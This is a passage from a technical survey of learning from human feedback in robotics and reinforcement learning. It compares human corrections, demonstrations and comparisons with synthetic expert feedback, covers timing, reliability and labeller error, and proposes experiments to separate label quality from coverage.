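People therefore tend to intervene after the mistake. Their corrections cover states in which the robot is already stuck, but often miss the earlier moment when a different action would have prevented this. An expert that a program restarts from saved states can cover both. The protocol may explain part of the pattern, since participants were supposed to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The progress rule also predicts takeovers only roughly. On held-out data it identified 61% of them, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted actually happened. The rule based on bad actions identified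 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct.

Experience also affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of navigating robots, novices waited for obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped. Some participants gave the robot a fixed amount of time to recover. Walls and dead ends also prompted people to intervene, so their feedback may cluster around visible obstacles. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models inattention with a threshold on the learner's error. A focused supervisor has a low threshold, while a distracted one reacts only to critical errors or not at all.

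Even a focused person would be too slow to correct the walker's stumble. The walker falls 45 steps, or 0.36 seconds, after catching its toe, so someone who needs half a second to notice and react would take control after it had fallen. Live human corrections would therefore contain no recoveries from this stumble, however many hours the person watched.

Experts waste effort if they take over too early and lose useful data if they take over too late. Suppose a robot arm can reliably reach for a handle, which takes 60 steps, but cannot do the 20-step grasp that follows. If the expert takes over at step 10, only 20 of the expert's 70 steps (29%) show the missing skill, compared with 80% for a takeover at step 55. By step 70, the arm has already got half the grasp wrong, and the expert may first have to back out. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the robot request help and adjust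 the timing based on the expert's first actions. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so the threshold for the next one drops. If the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the request came too early. With equal numbers of expert actions, this method gave higher success after training in most of the paper's tests. The same two signs could also show how well people time their own takeovers.

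Some systems let people return to a recent state before giving a correction. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator of a robot hand can return the robot to a chosen point in the last five seconds. The system stores only the robot's state, so an object that has rolled away stays where it is, whereas a simulator would restore both the robot and the object.

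Human coverage also shrinks as the learner improves. On one task in *Recova* (2026), people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth, though these samples are small. A synthetic expert would avoid this problem because it can keep labelling every state.

### What people do after taking over

Human corrections are often far from expert behaviour. For each action, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps from the goal the robot would be afterwards, and divided this by the estimate for the best action in the same state. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for human demonstrations. Measured over their full length, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from the goal. Between 52% and 70% of each participant's actions were better than the robot's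 own.

The gap between 3.16 and 1.91 may have causes other than people trying less hard when correcting. Demonstrations begin at a normal start, while corrections begin where the robot is stuck, and it may be harder to act well there. The comparison does not separate the effect of placement from that of quality. The reference policy may also solve the task differently. If it grasps an object from the left and the person grasps it from the right, the human action can score badly even though the person's plan works.

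Human control of the robot introduces further errors. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats human interventions as a mix of good and bad data, and cites evidence that a mismatch when the human takes over can make the robot's hand jump. The robot-hand system above avoids this by blending from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds. During the blend, it records the operator's command as the label, although the hand executes the blended command. The next state therefore does not result from the recorded action, which is also true of DAgger's labels.

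People may also correct behaviour that the reward does not penalise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a labeller looks at a segment and can replace the action in one state or leave the segment unchanged. The simulated labeller picks the state where the value of its own action most exceeds that of the learner's, while real people pick whatever bothers them. In Pong, the simulated labeller tended to hit the ball with the corner of the paddle. After 500 human labels, the learner hit it with a larger part of the paddle, as a person would. If both shots earn the same points, the simulated labeller would correct neither, so its feedback would omit such states.

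Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) provide the closest matched comparison for demonstrations in *SynthDemo-RL*. They trained the same robot model by cloning 50 demonstrations per task, either from people or from a program that had access to the exact object positions. The starting positions came from the same distribution in both cases. Averaged over three groups of tasks, the model succeeded 97.7% of the time with human demonstrations and 56.7% with synthetic ones.

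The program kept only successful attempts, but in one group it succeeded in 98.0% of them, so this filter could have removed few difficult starting positions. The learner still reached only 69.8% with the program's data in that group, compared with 99.0% with human data. In the group where Kingetsu and colleagues measured variation within a task, the synthetic demonstrations varied no less than the human ones, but their movements were jerkier. Limiting the program to human speeds removed much of the difference in motion, but raised the learner's success in that group only from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% with human data. The remaining gap may come from the shape of the movements, the program's tendency to grasp from above, or the exact positions, which the learner has to infer from camera images.

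Reinforcement learning then raised the learner trained on synthetic data to 96.0%. The synthetic demonstrations were thus poor examples to copy, but they helped the learner succeed some of the time, and it could improve from there through practice.

### Reliability by type of feedback

Since people find some kinds of feedback harder to give than others, a reward model should not trust all kinds equally. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit a separate reliability coefficient β for each type. Their model gives a choice c from a set of options the probability

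$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where r(c) is the total reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for. With two options and the usual default of β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If people pick the better of two segments that differ by 2 points only 73% of the time, instead of the 88% that this formula predicts, β is 0.5.

To measure β, Ghosal and colleagues tell people which reward to aim for, collect feedback, and find the value of β that makes that feedback most probable. They prove that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If a person picks an option that is d points worse than the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−βd). With d = 2, this limit is 0.14 for β = 1 and 0.00005 for β = 5. A model with β set too high can therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one such choice. Setting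 β too low mostly makes the model learn more slowly.

Reliability also affects which type of feedback is worth requesting. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so it carries a lot of information if the person is reliable. An unreliable person often demonstrates a path that reveals little. In a comparison, the program chooses both options, so it can make sure that either answer is informative. In simulation, demonstrations were the most informative type at high β and comparisons did better at low β, even when β was the same for both.

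Seven people then gave comparisons and demonstrations in a small grid world with slippery controls. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the program could choose which type of feedback to request. Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors, such as simulated short-sightedness, but not with simulated optimism about what would happen next.

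Ghosal and colleagues did not test corrections, and a single β per feedback type may not suit corrections. If people are less reliable when the robot is stuck, a β measured from normal starting states would be too high for the states where corrections begin. One remedy would be to measure β from saved states like the ones people will later correct.

### Synthetic feedback as a stand-in for people

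*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) argues that every evaluation should include synthetic feedback, because it is cheap and lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. The paper also lists what synthetic feedback leaves out, including fatigue, distraction, delays, misunderstandings and disagreement. Researchers can easily mistake fatigue for a coverage effect, because in online training the later questions come from later policies, so a tired labeller does worst on the newest behaviour.

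The evidence on how much synthetic feedback overstates results is mixed. In the walker study, the oracle's final lead ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), simulated ratings gave slightly better policies than ratings from eight people, who often gave different ratings to episodes with similar returns. Kingetsu and colleagues' synthetic demonstrations gave far worse results than human ones, so a researcher who used them in place of human data would have underestimated how well cloning from human demonstrations works.

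Random errors are also a poor model of human disagreement with the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradict the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen. Random labels would contradict it in about half, so reversing every human label would have made the labels more accurate. Noise like that in Metz and colleagues' simulated feedback, which mostly flips near-ties, cannot produce this much disagreement. Perhaps people judged how the pen looked in the hand while the reward measured something else.

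The ranking of methods matters more than their exact scores when choosing between them. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two tasks, then repeated the test with simulated people. Feedback from the simulated person who reacts to slow progress produced the same ranking as feedback from the real people. Feedback from the one who reacts to bad actions favoured a method that imitates corrections, and feedback from the one who steps in at random favoured another. This is good evidence that the timing of synthetic feedback can change a study's conclusions. It is weaker evidence for the slow-progress rule itself, because the researchers tuned that rule on human data from the same kind of task and compared only six methods.

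An oracle seems adequate for testing whether a method that learns from comparisons works at all, but risky for predicting how well it will work with people late in training. For corrections, the simulated person also needs human-like timing and mistakes. An expert policy also errs in states unfamiliar to it, but its mistakes can't replace human-like ones because nothing suggests that people find the same states difficult.

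### Separating label quality from coverage

The walker study already contains most of what is needed to separate the two for comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues gave every pair that the crowd had judged a second label from the oracle, to see how often the two agreed. They could also train on those labels. Let J(b, l) be the final score when the pairs come from the run steered by labeller b and the labels on them come from labeller l, with H for human and O for the oracle. The gap then splits into two parts:

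$$J(O,O)-J(H,H)=\underbrace{J(H,O)-J(H,H)}_{\text{labels}}+\underbrace{J(O,O)-J(H,O)}_{\text{coverage}}$$

For standing, the gap between synthetic and human feedback is 0.96 − 0.61 = 0.35. If oracle labels on the human run's pairs gave 0.90, better labels would account for 0.29 of the gap and different states for 0.06. If they gave 0.65, better labels would account for only 0.04. To keep the states fixed, each reward model would have to train on all ten rounds of pairs at once, and a new policy would then train on that reward model without further feedback. Since this changes the procedure, both original conditions would have to be rerun this way.

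The split can depend on the order, because good labels may help more on well-chosen pairs. A complete test therefore also needs J(O, H), which requires new people to judge the pairs from the oracle's run. They should see the pairs from all rounds in random order, so that they are not most tired when judging later behaviour. Because the true reward favours the oracle, a second group could judge the finished policies without knowing which is which.

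Corrections call for a simulated robot arm that people can steer, with a copy of the simulator's state saved at every step. People would first supervise the learner and take over when they like, while a program picks an equal number of restart points by its own rule. Then both people and a synthetic expert would correct the learner from both sets of points, for the same number of steps. This gives four datasets:

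| Starting points | Person corrects | Synthetic expert corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | usual human feedback | human timing, expert actions |
| Chosen by the program | program's timing, human actions | usual synthetic feedback |

Differences between the rows come from where the corrections start, but differences between the columns combine the effects of action quality and of the states visited, because a person and an expert soon reach different states even from the same start. To separate these effects, the expert could also label every state along the person's path, as in DAgger. This would produce a dataset with the person's states and the expert's actions. Comparing it with the person's own corrections would isolate the effect of action quality, and comparing it with the expert's own runs from the same points would show the effect of the states that each reaches after taking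 over.
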